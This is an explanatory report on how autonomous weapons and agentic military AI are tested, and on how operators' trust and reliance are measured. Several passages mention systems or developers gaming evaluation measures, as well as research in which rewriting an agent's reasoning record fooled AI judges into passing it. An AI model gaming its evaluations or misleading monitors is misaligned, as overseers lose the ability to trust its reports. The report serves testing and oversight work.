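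If the trials are a random sample of the situations the weapon will meet in the field, 299 successes demonstrate a reliability of 0.99 whether there are a thousand possible situations or a trillion, because the zero-failure formula does not include that number. Pollsters likewise do not need to interview a whole country. But Sparrow and colleagues argue that for autonomous systems nobody is likely to know how often each situation will occur, even without an enemy involved.

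Porter and colleagues give the example of a machine that goes ahead of troops and reports whether a route is mined. In a test on 100 mined routes and 100 clear ones, it correctly identifies 99 of the mined routes and 95 of the clear ones, for an apparent accuracy of 97%. If one route in ten is mined in the field, its warnings will be right 69% of the time. If one in a hundred is mined, they will be right only 17% of the time. A vehicle that acted on those warnings would turn away from many safe roads, possibly towards the village.

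Designed experiments also have limits. Tate and Sparrow say such experiments work when testers know which conditions matter, there are not too many of them, performance changes smoothly between the tested points, and testers know in advance where it is likely to change sharply. A car tyre meets these requirements because engineers understand its physics.

The route planner's choices do not change smoothly. Route A's score worsens gradually as its exposure rises, but at an exposure of 0.20 the vehicle abruptly switches to another road. If testers have the formula, they can calculate where routes tie and concentrate their trials there. If a trained neural network produces the exposure estimates, they may have no way of knowing where to look.

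### The missing answer key

A test oracle is the rule or person used to judge whether an observed behaviour was correct. Testers have a simple oracle for a gun, but no such oracle for a system's choice between two courses of action.

Testers can sometimes check a system's choices without a complete set of right answers. A computer can check millions of routes against a rule such as "never enter a marked minefield", even if nobody has worked out which route is best. Testers can also compare pairs of simulated missions. If a vehicle chooses route B over route A in the first mission, it should not switch to A in a second mission where B is safer and nothing else has changed. These checks catch clear mistakes with little effort, but they can't settle whether a route through a village was acceptable.

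Judging a choice by what the system could have known also helps. Suppose the system could tell only that route A's exposure was between 0.15 and 0.25. A's cost would then be between 55 and 65, and B's would be 60, so a fair examiner should accept either route. Examiners who would accept only B disagree with the exposure weight of 100, and they should raise that with whoever set it.

For harder cases, Porter and colleagues draw on how armies assess human tacticians. Expert instructors ask a student to explain a questionable decision, because the student's reasons predict performance in other situations better than the result does. The same approach could work for a machine if experts could inspect its reasons, but with many systems they can't.

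Testers can also measure progress during a mission. Porter and colleagues compare this to American football, where yards gained are a better guide than the final score to whether a play was wise. A mission may fail because the vehicle carried out a good plan badly. The earliest choices may matter most, but they are hard to connect statistically to the result. For the armed vehicle, testers might record its distance from houses, its time in view of the enemy and how many ways out it still had at each junction.

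Developers may tune the system to score well on such measures without making it any better at the mission. Porter and colleagues recommend using overlapping measures, keeping them "blind", and setting broader requirements for the mission as a whole. These steps make cheating harder, but somebody still has to decide what counts as a good mission.

### Succeeding for the wrong reason

Porter and colleagues describe a self-driving car that is trained and tested where the ground rises at the edge of the road, because of a kerb or a bank. The car may learn to look for the rise. It would then stay on the road in every test and appear to detect the edge perfectly. On a mountain road, where the ground drops away, it would find no rise and drive off the cliff.

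Successful trials on roads with kerbs would never reveal this fault, so a tester who watched for bad behaviour would find none until the car reached the cliff. Porter and colleagues therefore want testers to look for behaviour they failed to predict, whether good or bad. Testers would first work out which information the system bases its decisions on, use that account to predict what it will do in new situations, and then try to prove the account wrong. A tester who believed that the car recognised the road surface, for example, could have tried it on a flat road with no kerb. Porter and colleagues also point out that commanders can plan around bad behaviour if it is predictable. An unexplained success is much less useful for planning.

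When a choice goes wrong, the repair depends on the cause. Sparrow and colleagues divide a decision into perception, reasoning and selection. Suppose the armed vehicle drives into a riverbed just before a flood. It may have misclassified water as wet sand in its camera images, which is a fault of perception. It may have registered heavy rain in the hills but failed to predict the flood, which is poor reasoning. Or it may have predicted the flood and entered anyway, which is a bad choice in their strict sense, because its assessment of its surroundings was correct but its action went against the mission's priorities. If the designers gave it no way to record rainfall, its model of the world was incomplete, and better reasoning would not have helped.

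Sparrow and colleagues apply this to the 2018 accident in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Writing before investigators had finished, they listed several possible explanations. The car might have misidentified the pedestrian as something harmless, misjudged where she was, or calculated that she would be out of the way in time. It might also have detected the danger but left the response to the human driver, because its designers wanted to avoid braking for false alarms. All four would look the same to a bystander, so telling them apart requires instruments that record what the system perceived and inferred, as well as what it did.

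### Faults that every copy shares

In February 2007, six F-22 fighters were crossing the Pacific when their computers crashed, disabling navigation, fuel systems and some communications. Wood says the software apparently could not handle the change of date at the international date line. The aircraft got home safely, and engineers soon fixed the problem. The fighters had pilots and conventional software, but the incident illustrates a risk that Sparrow and colleagues raise for autonomous systems, which is that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly at the same moment.

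Suppose each of six vehicles has a 1% chance of mistaking a bog for firm ground. If their mistakes were independent, all six would make the mistake about once in a trillion times. If they run the same software and see the same bog, all six could make it almost once in a hundred times. A commander who sends six vehicles so that some will get through may therefore have little more chance of success than with one. Even a correct reliability figure for one vehicle can mislead the commander about the group.

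Sharing software has advantages too. Engineers can learn about the whole fleet from a fault in one vehicle and send every vehicle the repair.

### Decisions that change after the test

Some systems could also change without a repair. If the armed vehicle revises its exposure estimates from experience, several quiet trips along route A could lower A's estimated exposure from 0.20 to 0.19, and the vehicle would start taking A every time. Nobody would have installed new software, so nothing would prompt a new test. Route A may be safer than first estimated, or the enemy may not have arrived yet.

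In Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, Ayeza Areej, a researcher in Islamabad, argues that certification means less for a weapon that keeps learning, because it describes the weapon at one point in time. She calls this the next challenge and acknowledges that the weapons in the recent incidents she cites from Ukraine were not adapting to battlefield data. Sparrow and colleagues suggest a compromise: let the system keep learning, but don't let it act on what it has learned until people have reviewed it. That would keep the test results relevant but sacrifice the quick adaptation that made learning attractive.

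### An enemy who chooses the conditions

The enemy can exploit a close decision. If the planner scores routes A and B at 60 each, where lower is better, a decoy gun beside route B might raise that route's estimated exposure from 0.05 to 0.07. Route B then scores 62, and the vehicle takes A, where the real guns are. The enemy can do this without a software fault in the planner or access to its computer.

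A failure rate measured over random missions means less when an opponent can cause the failures. A mistake that happens in one random mission in 10,000 could happen in every mission once an opponent has learned how to cause it. Decoys fool human drivers too, but a trick that works on one machine may work on all of them. Porter and colleagues suggest comparing how quickly opponents can find such tricks with how quickly the weapon's developers can counter them. A single test before fielding could not provide that comparison.

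### What a review of 240 testing practices found

The most systematic account of the assumptions behind conventional testing concerns software that helps commanders plan and direct forces, not weapons. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) studied "agentic" systems, by which they mean AI that pursues a goal without step-by-step instructions and may use outside tools, retain memories and delegate tasks to other AI programs. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and asked what each practice assumed about the system being tested. They found eight assumptions and concluded that agentic systems weaken all of them.

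| What testers assume | How agentic systems weaken it |
|---|---|
| They can divide possible behaviour into classes and sample each one | The system puts together new actions as it goes |
| They can specify the inputs in advance | The system chooses which sources to consult |
| They know what the system will connect to | It can gain tools and platforms after certification |
| Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | Each step affects the next, and memories carry over |
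| Results stay valid until somebody declares a change | Memory changes behaviour without a new version |
| The objective stays fixed | The system can reorder its priorities |
| Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | The parts exchange messages that nobody specified |
| An operator can understand the system and step in | Speed, opacity and delegation make this harder |

One of their examples resembles the problem of the two roads. A system proposes moving a maintenance unit to another area. It also proposes moving the unit protecting the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester who groups both moves under "reassign a unit" and samples only the maintenance move would miss the dangerous one.

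Richard and colleagues think testing could still support narrower claims if the methods mature. Testers could show that the system is fit for one role under stated conditions, rather than in general. They could judge the steps it took as well as the result, and show that a separate check blocks certain actions before they happen. They could also repeat the same task to learn how much the system's behaviour normally varies, so that they can recognise a real change later.

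Judging the steps a system took raises the same problem again, because there is no answer key to grade them against. One proposed solution is for another AI model to grade the record of what the system did. But Richard and colleagues report that no such judge performed well on every type of task in the first benchmark graded by experts. In other research they cite, changing a system's written reasoning without changing its actions raised the rate at which judges wrongly passed it by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues recommend using these judges to explore results and decide which need a closer look, but not to certify a system.

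The review's findings are less firm than the count of 240 suggests. Richard and colleagues inferred the weaknesses from descriptions of the systems and methods, without running tests. They had no access to classified work. They identified human supervision as a problem but did not assess how to solve it. They also excluded narrow rule-based systems and older forms of machine learning. A planner that only applies the cost formula is far simpler than the software they studied, because its objective is fixed and it always chooses the same route given the same inputs. Their findings would apply more directly to a weapon that remembers past missions and divides its task among several drones.

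### Human soldiers cannot be specified in advance either

Armies already give weapons to soldiers whose behaviour nobody can predict in detail. They have no specification of what a soldier will do in every situation, and they don't watch a recruit complete 30,000 missions before issuing a rifle. Tate and Sparrow acknowledge that nobody tries to demonstrate that an infantryman will never shoot a civilian. It seems unfair to hold a machine to a stricter standard than a soldier.

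Porter and colleagues accept part of this argument. They reject the claim that nobody knows how to test machine decisions, and recommend starting from how people earn licences. But a driving test can be short because the examiner already knows so much about people. A sixteen-year-old who passes a brief eye test can be expected to see the road much as other drivers do, and presumably wants to stay alive. An examiner can't assume either about a self-driving car.

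Wojton, Porter and colleagues (2019), in *Operational Testing of Systems with Autonomy*, make the same point about walking. An 18-year-old can probably walk on sand, snow and asphalt, because people have a general method of walking that works on all of them. A machine that has crossed asphalt a thousand times may have no such method. Licensing a person relies on years of real but untested experience, and a machine's developers have to provide evidence in place of that experience.

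This is a good argument against sending a weapon to war just because it has passed the equivalent of a driving test. It is a weaker argument for never fielding one, because people's general abilities do not prevent them from panicking, getting tired or committing crimes. Armies tolerate these failures partly because they can hold the soldier responsible. As the Homeland Security News Wire article points out, a machine cannot bear legal or moral responsibility, so the blame has to fall on someone among its commanders, operators, designers and certifiers.

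Medical training is a closer model than the driving test. Junior doctors begin with less risky procedures under supervision and earn more independence as they show competence. Porter and colleagues propose something similar for systems that are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate convincingly. The armed vehicle might first carry supplies with its gun disabled, while recording which targets it would have attacked. Officers could compare those records with what soldiers there decided, and let the vehicle do more as the evidence improved. The records would show its choices in real terrain among real people, although an enemy might behave differently towards a vehicle that had started to shoot.

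## The case for testing the operator and the machine together

When officers spend months watching an armed vehicle make good decisions with its gun disabled, they learn something about the vehicle, but they also get used to agreeing with it. Some testers therefore want to certify the vehicle and its operator as one system. They would have ordinary operators supervise the vehicle in trials and count the bad decisions that neither the vehicle nor the operator catches.

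*Should you Rely on That AI?* (2024), a report on a 2021 workshop at the University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS), makes testing the operator and the machine together its first recommendation. Workshop participants complained that developers treat the operator as an afterthought, or even as a limit on the machine's performance. ARLIS wants testers to ask whether operators use a tool appropriately, and considers relying on it wrongly as much of a problem as not using it.

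*Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (Tate, 2021), a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, includes the operator in its definition of a trustworthy system. The system must dependably do its job and do nothing undesirable when people use it correctly, and the people it is meant to work with must dependably use it correctly. A self-driving car that needs its driver to act suddenly after hours of boredom fails the second condition, however well it drives the rest of the time. By the same reasoning, an army can't count an operator's veto as a safeguard until it has tested operators using the veto.

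### How over-trust develops

Much of the theory comes from two reviews of how people use automation. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley described misuse and disuse, and added a third term, "abuse", for automating a task without considering how this affects the people who remain. Those people do whatever the machine cannot, which often includes monitoring it. How well they monitor it depends on how busy they are, how reliable the machine is, and how clearly it shows what it is doing.

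In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained complacency mainly as a matter of attention, occurring when other tasks compete with watching the machine. An operator who has to answer a radio and supervise three other vehicles will spend less time watching the vehicle that rarely needs help. When a route the operator did not check turns out well, the operator checks the next one less carefully, a pattern Parasuraman and Manzey compared to "learned carelessness".

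Meanwhile, the operator loses awareness and skill. Someone who has not studied the map may not know that the route follows a riverbed, and after six months of approving routes may be slower at planning one. An operator who becomes suspicious of a route may be unable to say what is wrong with it or suggest a better one.

The operator may get no warning when conditions change. The vehicle can display a route through a shelled town as promptly as one across open fields, and in the same format. Its planner may not detect that it has left the conditions it handles well.

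Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice did not remove it. They also concluded that training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgement. This bias affected teams as well as individuals, so adding a second operator may not solve the problem.

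Showing the operator the machine's reasons may not prevent over-trust either. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024) reports research in which users did not examine each explanation critically and sometimes trusted the system more simply because it gave one. Extra information can also overload operators, who then rely on the machine because they have no time to do anything else.

Razin, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, and Alexander, of the Pentagon's operational testing office, also explain why first impressions matter. Depending on the task, users may never begin to trust a system that performs below about 70% to 85%. Once they trust it, they can keep trusting it despite obvious mistakes. In simulated emergencies, people followed robots out of buildings after seeing them make errors that would have caused serious injuries or deaths. So an operator who first used the vehicle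 in a shelled town, where it chose well 70% of the time, might never have relied on it. An operator who learned to trust it in open country might keep relying on it in the town.

This is hard to reconcile with the evidence that people lose trust quickly after seeing an error. Razin and Alexander themselves describe trust in technology as brittle. How people react to an error probably depends on the task, the stress and the kind of mistake, which is a good reason to test that reaction in the people who will operate the weapon.

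### A model of the team's errors

Simple arithmetic shows why over-trust can go unnoticed in testing. Suppose the machine decides correctly with probability p, and the operator catches a share c of its errors. A bad decision gets through only if the machine makes an error and the operator misses it:

team error rate = (1 − p)(1 − c)

The table compares a complacent operator, who catches 10% of errors, with a careful one, who catches 80%. The figures are invented.

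| Conditions | Machine's accuracy (p) | Share of errors caught (c) | Bad decisions that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.9% |
| Familiar | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.2% |
| Unfamiliar | 0.70 | 0.10 | 27% |
| Unfamiliar | 0.70 | 0.80 | 6% |

Careful checking prevents seven bad decisions per thousand in familiar conditions, so a commander could reasonably conclude that it is not worth the time. In unfamiliar conditions, it prevents 210 per thousand. An army that tested only in familiar conditions would see error rates below 1% for both operators and might certify either team. When the machine's accuracy falls to 0.70, the operator would have to catch 97% of its errors to keep the team's error rate at 0.9%.

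If missed errors have no visible consequences, the complacent operator is also slow to discover that conditions have changed. This operator notices one machine error per thousand decisions in familiar conditions and 30 per thousand in unfamiliar ones. Even at the higher rate, the operator has only a 26% chance of noticing an error in the first ten decisions after the change, and misses an average of 2.7 errors in those ten. The careful operator has a 94% chance of noticing at least one.

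The model leaves out a lot. It counts a slow route and an attack on civilians as equally bad, and it assumes that the operator always has time to step in and never rejects a good decision. It also keeps c fixed when conditions change. A worried operator might check more carefully in a shelled town. But the machine's errors might also be harder to spot in new conditions, because if the planner misclassifies a riverbed as a road, the operator may make the same mistake. In that case c would fall along with p, and the team would do even worse than the table suggests.

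### How testers measure trust and reliance

Researchers usually measure trust by surveying users. Razin and Alexander count more than 60 proposed surveys of trust in automation, robots and computers, and the quality of these surveys varies widely. Some produce one overall score, while others measure parts of trust separately, such as whether users think the system is competent and whether they think it shares their goal. Users can fill in a short survey during a mission, but a long one has to wait until the mission is over. Surveys capture only what people are aware of and willing to report.

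Testers can measure reliance by recording how often operators accept or override the machine's choices, but they need separate acceptance rates for good and bad choices. If 95% of the machine's routes are good, an operator who approves 95% may have rejected exactly the bad ones, or may have approved routes without looking at them. The share of bad routes that the operator rejects is c in the model.

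Eye trackers can show whether the operator looked at the village before approving a route through it, and wristbands can record heart rate and the skin's electrical activity. Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, describe physiological measures of trust as promising but exploratory, and say that cost, training and intrusive equipment limit their use. The results also need interpreting, because an operator can look at a riverbed without thinking about rain, and a racing heart may have more to do with nearby shelling than with the vehicle.

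Measuring c directly is hard when the machine is accurate. At an accuracy of 0.99, 300 decisions will contain about three errors, too few to show how often an operator catches them. Testers can instead plant errors by having the machine recommend bad routes. But if one route in five is bad, operators may learn to check far more carefully than they would in the field.

Tate gives a medical example of how trials can mislead. In controlled experiments, AI systems that interpret medical images helped doctors identify cancers. In clinical practice, the systems increased costs without improving detection, and in some cases patients did worse. One explanation is the "laboratory effect", in which people behave differently because they know they are in an experiment.

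### An experiment with planted drone routes

Hartzler and colleagues planted bad advice in a simulated search for tornado survivors in Houston. They analysed results from 28 people, including 11 who had served in the military and five who had worked as drone pilots or sensor operators. Each person flew four 12-minute missions, supervising four or eight drones. The researchers did not tell participants that the system's suggested flight paths would switch between good and poor every three minutes. The poor ones might send a drone through smoke or out of the search area.

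Participants could inspect a suggestion before deciding, or accept or reject it unseen. Every 30 seconds during the mission, they were also prompted to rate their trust from 1 to 5 by pressing keys. The system presented 841 sets of suggestions, and participants inspected about 81% of them. They accepted only 23 sets without looking and rejected 96.

Participants who reported more trust were more likely to accept suggestions without inspecting them. When participants did inspect suggestions, they accepted good ones much more often than poor ones, but they still accepted some poor ones. Only 15 of the 28 participants reported noticing that the quality varied. When a mission began with poor suggestions, participants rejected more of the good ones that came later.

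This group showed little over-trust, but the conditions made checking easy. Hartzler and colleagues think the workload was too low to force participants to choose between checking and other tasks. The missions were also short, and the participants were not under fire. The experiment shows that testers can plant errors and collect trust ratings in the same mission. It provides much less evidence about how an operator behaves after six months with a good machine.

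Better measurement would also help researchers judge possible remedies. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller surveyed studies of how to calibrate trust and found that the choice of measure often limited what the studies could show.

### Armed robots at Fort Carson

The US Army tried some of these methods with armed robotic vehicles at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes how soldiers from one platoon controlled the robots from inside modified armoured vehicles. Eight soldiers trained as robot operators and gunners, and four trained to run the control vehicles. They practised in simulation and then on the real vehicles before live-fire exercises.

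The four robot crews generally shot well. A crew passed an engagement by scoring at least 70 points out of 100. Brewer and colleagues give scores for seven engagements, of which two crews passed all seven, one passed six, and the least experienced crew passed three. *Manned-Unmanned Teaming Passes Experimental Muster*, an article from the military communications association AFCEA, reported mostly positive reviews from Army officials and non-commissioned officers while the wider experiment was under way.

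The crews' questionnaire answers were much less positive. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral, the robots' operators rated the vehicle's trustworthiness 1.57 on average, and the gunners rated it 3.50. They rated its autonomous capabilities 1.43 and 2.00, respectively. Soldiers chose to do many tasks by hand and were slow to use the new technology even after substantial training. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the technology's immaturity was partly to blame. The vehicles had technical faults, and safety rules limited their speed when they drove themselves.

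The gunners rated the self-driving poorly even though they had not used it. They may have picked up that opinion from the operators, which is one reason to test whole crews. Brewer and colleagues also studied recordings of crews' conversations. Words such as "look" and "saw" made up about 6% to 8% of the language in most of the runs they analysed, but about 4% in the run with the lowest score. Four transcripts are too few to show that this measure works, but future studies could test it.

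The scores are not evidence that the soldiers trusted the self-driving too little. Crews earned those scores while doing much of the work by hand, so good shooting is little indication of how well the self-driving worked. To judge whether the soldiers trusted it too little, testers would need to know how often it drove well in the same conditions. The trial is also weak evidence about other crews, because it included so few soldiers and their ratings varied widely.

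### The Center for Calibrated Trust and its survey

In 2023, the Pentagon's research and engineering office and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute launched the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) to develop ways of showing that military AI is trustworthy, with an emphasis on how people and machines interact. The university's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems* reported that there were no established standards for measuring calibrated trust.

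For CaTE, an Army laboratory developed a survey about armed robots. Its researchers thought existing questionnaires missed what mattered to soldiers in battle and relied too much on evidence from civilians or inexperienced personnel. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes six events involving 114 soldiers. The events included a table-top exercise, a virtual battlefield, three weeks of mock combat by day and night, and live firing. Most of the robots were armed drones and armed four-legged machines.

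The researchers consulted experienced soldiers about the questions, which were meant to get respondents to compare the AI with a "battle buddy" on matters such as staying hidden, giving covering fire and avoiding attacks on friendly troops. At several events, soldiers answered before training, after training and after using the weapon, so the researchers could see whether their trust changed. The researchers also spent a month with soldiers during the mock combat, recording them with body cameras and microphones as they planned and carried out missions.

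At the live-fire event, the researchers assigned soldiers to three groups whose drones performed with varying success. This was a promising test of calibration, because the soldiers' trust should have varied with their drone's performance. The exercise ended when all three drones had broken. A four-legged robot also malfunctioned, so only four of the six soldiers assigned to it could adjust its sights and finish a practice round.

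Mezzacappa and colleagues then used factor analysis, which finds groups of questions people tend to answer in similar ways, on data from three of the events. One group concerned whether the machine worked and followed the plan, another its danger or negligence, and another how it compared with a soldier. The last group contained positive questions about trust but pointed in the opposite direction from the rest. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version of the survey "may not be a clear measure of trust". They suspected that confusing questions, including some that asked two things at once, were partly responsible. They planned to improve the survey and were still analysing much of the other data.

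In April 2025, the Software Engineering Institute published CaTE's guidebook, by Andrew Mellinger, Tyler Brooks, Christopher Fairfax and Daniel Justice, for people who develop and test autonomous weapons that use machine learning. It covers both the weapon's reliability and the operator's trust, which is a practical step towards certifying the two together. But the Army's results from the same year suggest that testers still lacked a dependable survey for soldiers using armed robots.

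### The cost of too little trust

An operator who keeps rejecting good decisions can also get people killed. Suppose the careful operator in the model still catches 80% of the machine's errors, but also rejects 5% of its good choices and replaces each with a bad one. The team's error rate then includes the needless overrides:

team error rate = (1 − p)(1 − c) + 0.05 × p

In open country, where conditions are familiar, this suspicious operator's team makes bad decisions about 5.2% of the time, compared with 0.9% for the team with the complacent operator, who never rejects a good choice. In a shelled town, where conditions are unfamiliar, the suspicious operator's team makes bad decisions 9.5% of the time, compared with 27% for the complacent operator's team.

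Delay can do just as much harm. A ship's crew that stops to check every target may not have time to shoot down an incoming missile. Soldiers who leave a robot behind because they don't trust it may have to go up a mined road themselves. King's College London's *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* (2021) described armed forces' trust in such systems as underdeveloped.

Trying to increase operators' trust whenever it is low would be a mistake. Razin and Alexander point out that vendors generally benefit from maximum trust, whereas testers should measure how closely trust matches what the system can do. They attribute Patriot's shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003 partly to overconfidence. Training operators to accept more of the machine's choices might prevent needless overrides in one campaign but cause disasters in the next.

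### Should testers measure trust at all?

Tate thinks talk of "trust" often confuses testers because people need different things from a weapon. A commander needs good evidence that it is fit for a particular use, while an operator needs to rely on it in the right situations. When American Airlines brought back the Boeing 737 Max, it publicised that the captain's wife and the first officer's mother were on the first flight. This may have reassured passengers, but it was irrelevant to regulators. Tate would replace general talk of trust with two aims: evidence that the system is trustworthy, and appropriate reliance by its users.

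The state of the research partly supports this criticism. Razin and Alexander count more than a hundred academic definitions of trust in technology. *Trusted Partners*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes trust as confidence that a system will reach reliable conclusions and accomplish its tasks. Razin and Alexander's definition also involves giving the system power over some of one's goals. A soldier could have that confidence without giving the system that power, so surveys based on the two definitions might produce different results. In the drone experiment, trust ratings matched some of the participants' behaviour but did not meaningfully correlate with how well they did in the mission.

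Reliance is useful to measure because testers can observe it. If an operator approves eight of ten planted bad routes, the army has a problem whatever the operator's survey answers are. But a record of approvals doesn't show why the operator approved the routes. An operator who believes the vehicle is never wrong might benefit from better information about its limits, while an overloaded operator needs fewer vehicles to watch. Razin and Alexander therefore recommend combining surveys with measures of behaviour, and reject the idea that trust is impossible or pointless to measure.

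Tate has the better argument when the army is deciding whether to field a weapon. The army most needs to know how many bad decisions get past the operator in each kind of situation, and a trust score can't provide that number. Surveys are more useful for finding out why the number is high. Tate accepts that operators' attitudes affect how well the team performs, so his disagreement with Razin and Alexander is narrower than it first appears.

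Testers who measure reliance instead of trust still have to account for time. Razin and Alexander say that tests must give operators long enough with a system for trust to build, and that testers must repeat the tests as the system changes. An operator who has used the vehicle for two weeks may still study every route. The army also needs to know what that operator does after six months without a visible mistake, when the vehicle may be running different software.

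## How US military evaluators are told to build up evidence

The Pentagon's official approach is to keep testing a weapon for as long as it is in service, because its software and its operators' habits both change. Testers gather many kinds of evidence, including simulations, field trials and records of real missions, and gather more when the weapon or its surroundings change.

CSIAC (2025), a Department of Defense information centre, explains that instructions and manuals set out what testers must do, while guidebooks describe how to do it. A programme that is short of time can depart from a guidebook, because it is only advice. But if the programme is on the operational test office's oversight list, it needs that office's approval to depart from the manual on testing AI.

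### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets testing rules for every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, however the Pentagon buys it. Testers have to check the hardware and software, run realistic developmental and operational tests, and look for emergent behaviour, which is unplanned behaviour that arises when parts of a system interact. The weapon should work as expected even against an enemy who adapts to it.

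Before formal development, senior reviewers, including the under secretary for research and engineering, examine a system's design and the plan for testing it. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering, and the reviewers examine the test results.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
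| Human judgement | The design allows for it | Demonstrations show that the weapon, its controls and its training allow for it |
| Testing | Plans cover realistic conditions and enemy action | Testers have assessed the weapon in those conditions |
| Faults | The design keeps failures rare and limits their effects | Tests show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour |
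| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The weapon must also finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator. The route-choosing vehicle might have to break off if it is still searching for tanks at noon, or if it goes more than three kilometres from the crossroads. These limits restrict the damage from a bad choice but do not prevent one, because the village may be within three kilometres of the crossroads.

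The directive sets no pass mark. It calls for a standard of testing that matches the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, and makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. No single figure would suit both an anti-missile gun at sea and a vehicle beside a village, so leaving one out is reasonable. But because the directive sets no threshold itself, two groups of reviewers could follow it and still reach opposite decisions from the same test report.

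The rules for updates are more exact. They are based on operating states, which for the vehicle might be "driving", "waiting for the operator" or "engaging". If an update adds a state, testers may have to examine how the vehicle behaves in it. If an update adds no state but lets the vehicle go from "driving" to "engaging" without waiting for the operator, testers may have to repeat operational testing of the whole weapon.

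Senior reviewers must review the weapon again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those they approved. The directive does not define "substantially", so it is unclear whether changing one number in a formula would count. For example, if engineers cut the planner's weight on danger from 100 to 50, the vehicle starts taking the faster, more dangerous road.

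### Whether the directive is still in force

In May 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told a Senate hearing that policy on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating". Military Times reports that he gave three reasons: the weapons may soon be able to do more, adversaries can also do more, and the department had learned lessons in Iran. He expected the policy to distinguish levels of risk and to change more often. Senator Joni Ernst complained at the same hearing that the department was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions faster than the directive was designed to handle.

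It remains unclear whether the department has issued the update that the president ordered the following month. If the update dropped the senior review but kept the testing rules, testers would produce the same evidence for less senior readers. If it weakened the testing rules instead, the senior officials would still meet but would have less evidence to consider.

### The manual for operational testers

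*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing of autonomous systems and other systems that use AI. It came from the Department of Defense's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions.

Under the manual's rules, developers train a model on one set of data, tune it on another, and share a third with the testers. The testers also keep an independent set that developers never see, which includes situations like those in training, unfamiliar situations, and incorrect inputs.

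Keeping the test set secret matters because developers could otherwise pick whichever version of a system happens to score best on it. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of an image classifier, each right 90% of the time, and scores them all on the same 100 pictures. If the scores differ only by luck, the best version will get about 95 right. The developer may honestly report 95% accuracy, but that version will be right on only about 90% of new pictures. Secrecy also becomes less effective over time, because testers reveal part of the hidden set each time they explain a failure. The manual calls for the set to grow, which should help.

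The manual also suggests differential testing, in which testers give two similar programs the same missions and study the cases where the programs' choices differ. This picks out doubtful choices even when nobody knows the best route in advance, but it misses any mistake that both programs make.

Testers also have to find out whether operators can predict what the system will do, including when it leaves the conditions it was built for, and whether they notice unexpected behaviour and react in time. Advocates of testing the operator and the machine together want answers to similar questions.

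But the manual has a large gap because it excludes reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn a high score, as well as generative AI and other advanced types of AI. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which software learns from examples labelled with the right answers, such as photographs marked "tank" or "truck". The Department of Defense says it will update the manual when test procedures for the excluded types are mature.

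The official procedures cover a classifier that recognises tanks, but not a planner that learned to choose roads by driving a million simulated missions. The general duty to test still applies to that planner. Admitting that procedures are missing is better than publishing bad ones, but testers most need help with learned choices of action.

### Turning "best route" into requirements

The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook on developmental testing of autonomous systems gives more detailed advice. It covers military systems that act physically and independently, which includes the armed vehicle but not software that only advises a commander. For that software, there is a companion volume, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). The autonomy guidebook lists 13 specific difficulties, from vague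 requirements to software that keeps learning, and matches them to 29 methods.

For the route-choosing vehicle, testers could ask the army to replace "take the best route" with requirements like these:

| What the army wants | What testers can check |
|---|---|
| Keep away from civilians | The vehicle does not pass within 200 metres of an occupied house if an open route takes less than 15 minutes longer |
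| Respect protected places | The vehicle never enters hospital grounds marked on its map |
| Don't gamble on close calls | The vehicle asks the operator when its two best routes score within five points of each other |

The last requirement would cover the tie between routes A and B, which both scored 60. For the first, someone has to choose the 15-minute limit when writing the requirement, so the argument about it happens then rather than during testing. If the only other road takes 16 minutes longer, the vehicle can drive past the houses and still meet the requirement.

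*Safe and Effective*, a 2025 study of Pentagon testing from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that testers, operators and programme offices discuss such measures early and keep revising them. It warns that technical scores may not reflect how a system performs in a mission. It also recommends that the offices responsible for AI ethics help turn principles such as "equitability" into something testers can measure.

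### Searching for the point where the choice flips

The next step is simulation, where the guidebook's methods include an automated search for outliers and boundaries. A boundary is a point at which a small change in conditions makes the vehicle choose differently. Testers can find one without knowing how the planner works.

To see how, put a simulated enemy gun near route A. When the gun is right beside the road, the vehicle takes route B. When the gun is 4,000 metres away, it takes route A. Somewhere in between the choice flips, and testers can find the place by repeatedly trying the midpoint:

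| Run | Distance of gun from route A | Route chosen | The choice flips between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 m | A | 0 and 2,000 m |
| 2 | 1,000 m | B | 1,000 and 2,000 m |
| 3 | 1,500 m | B | 1,500 and 2,000 m |
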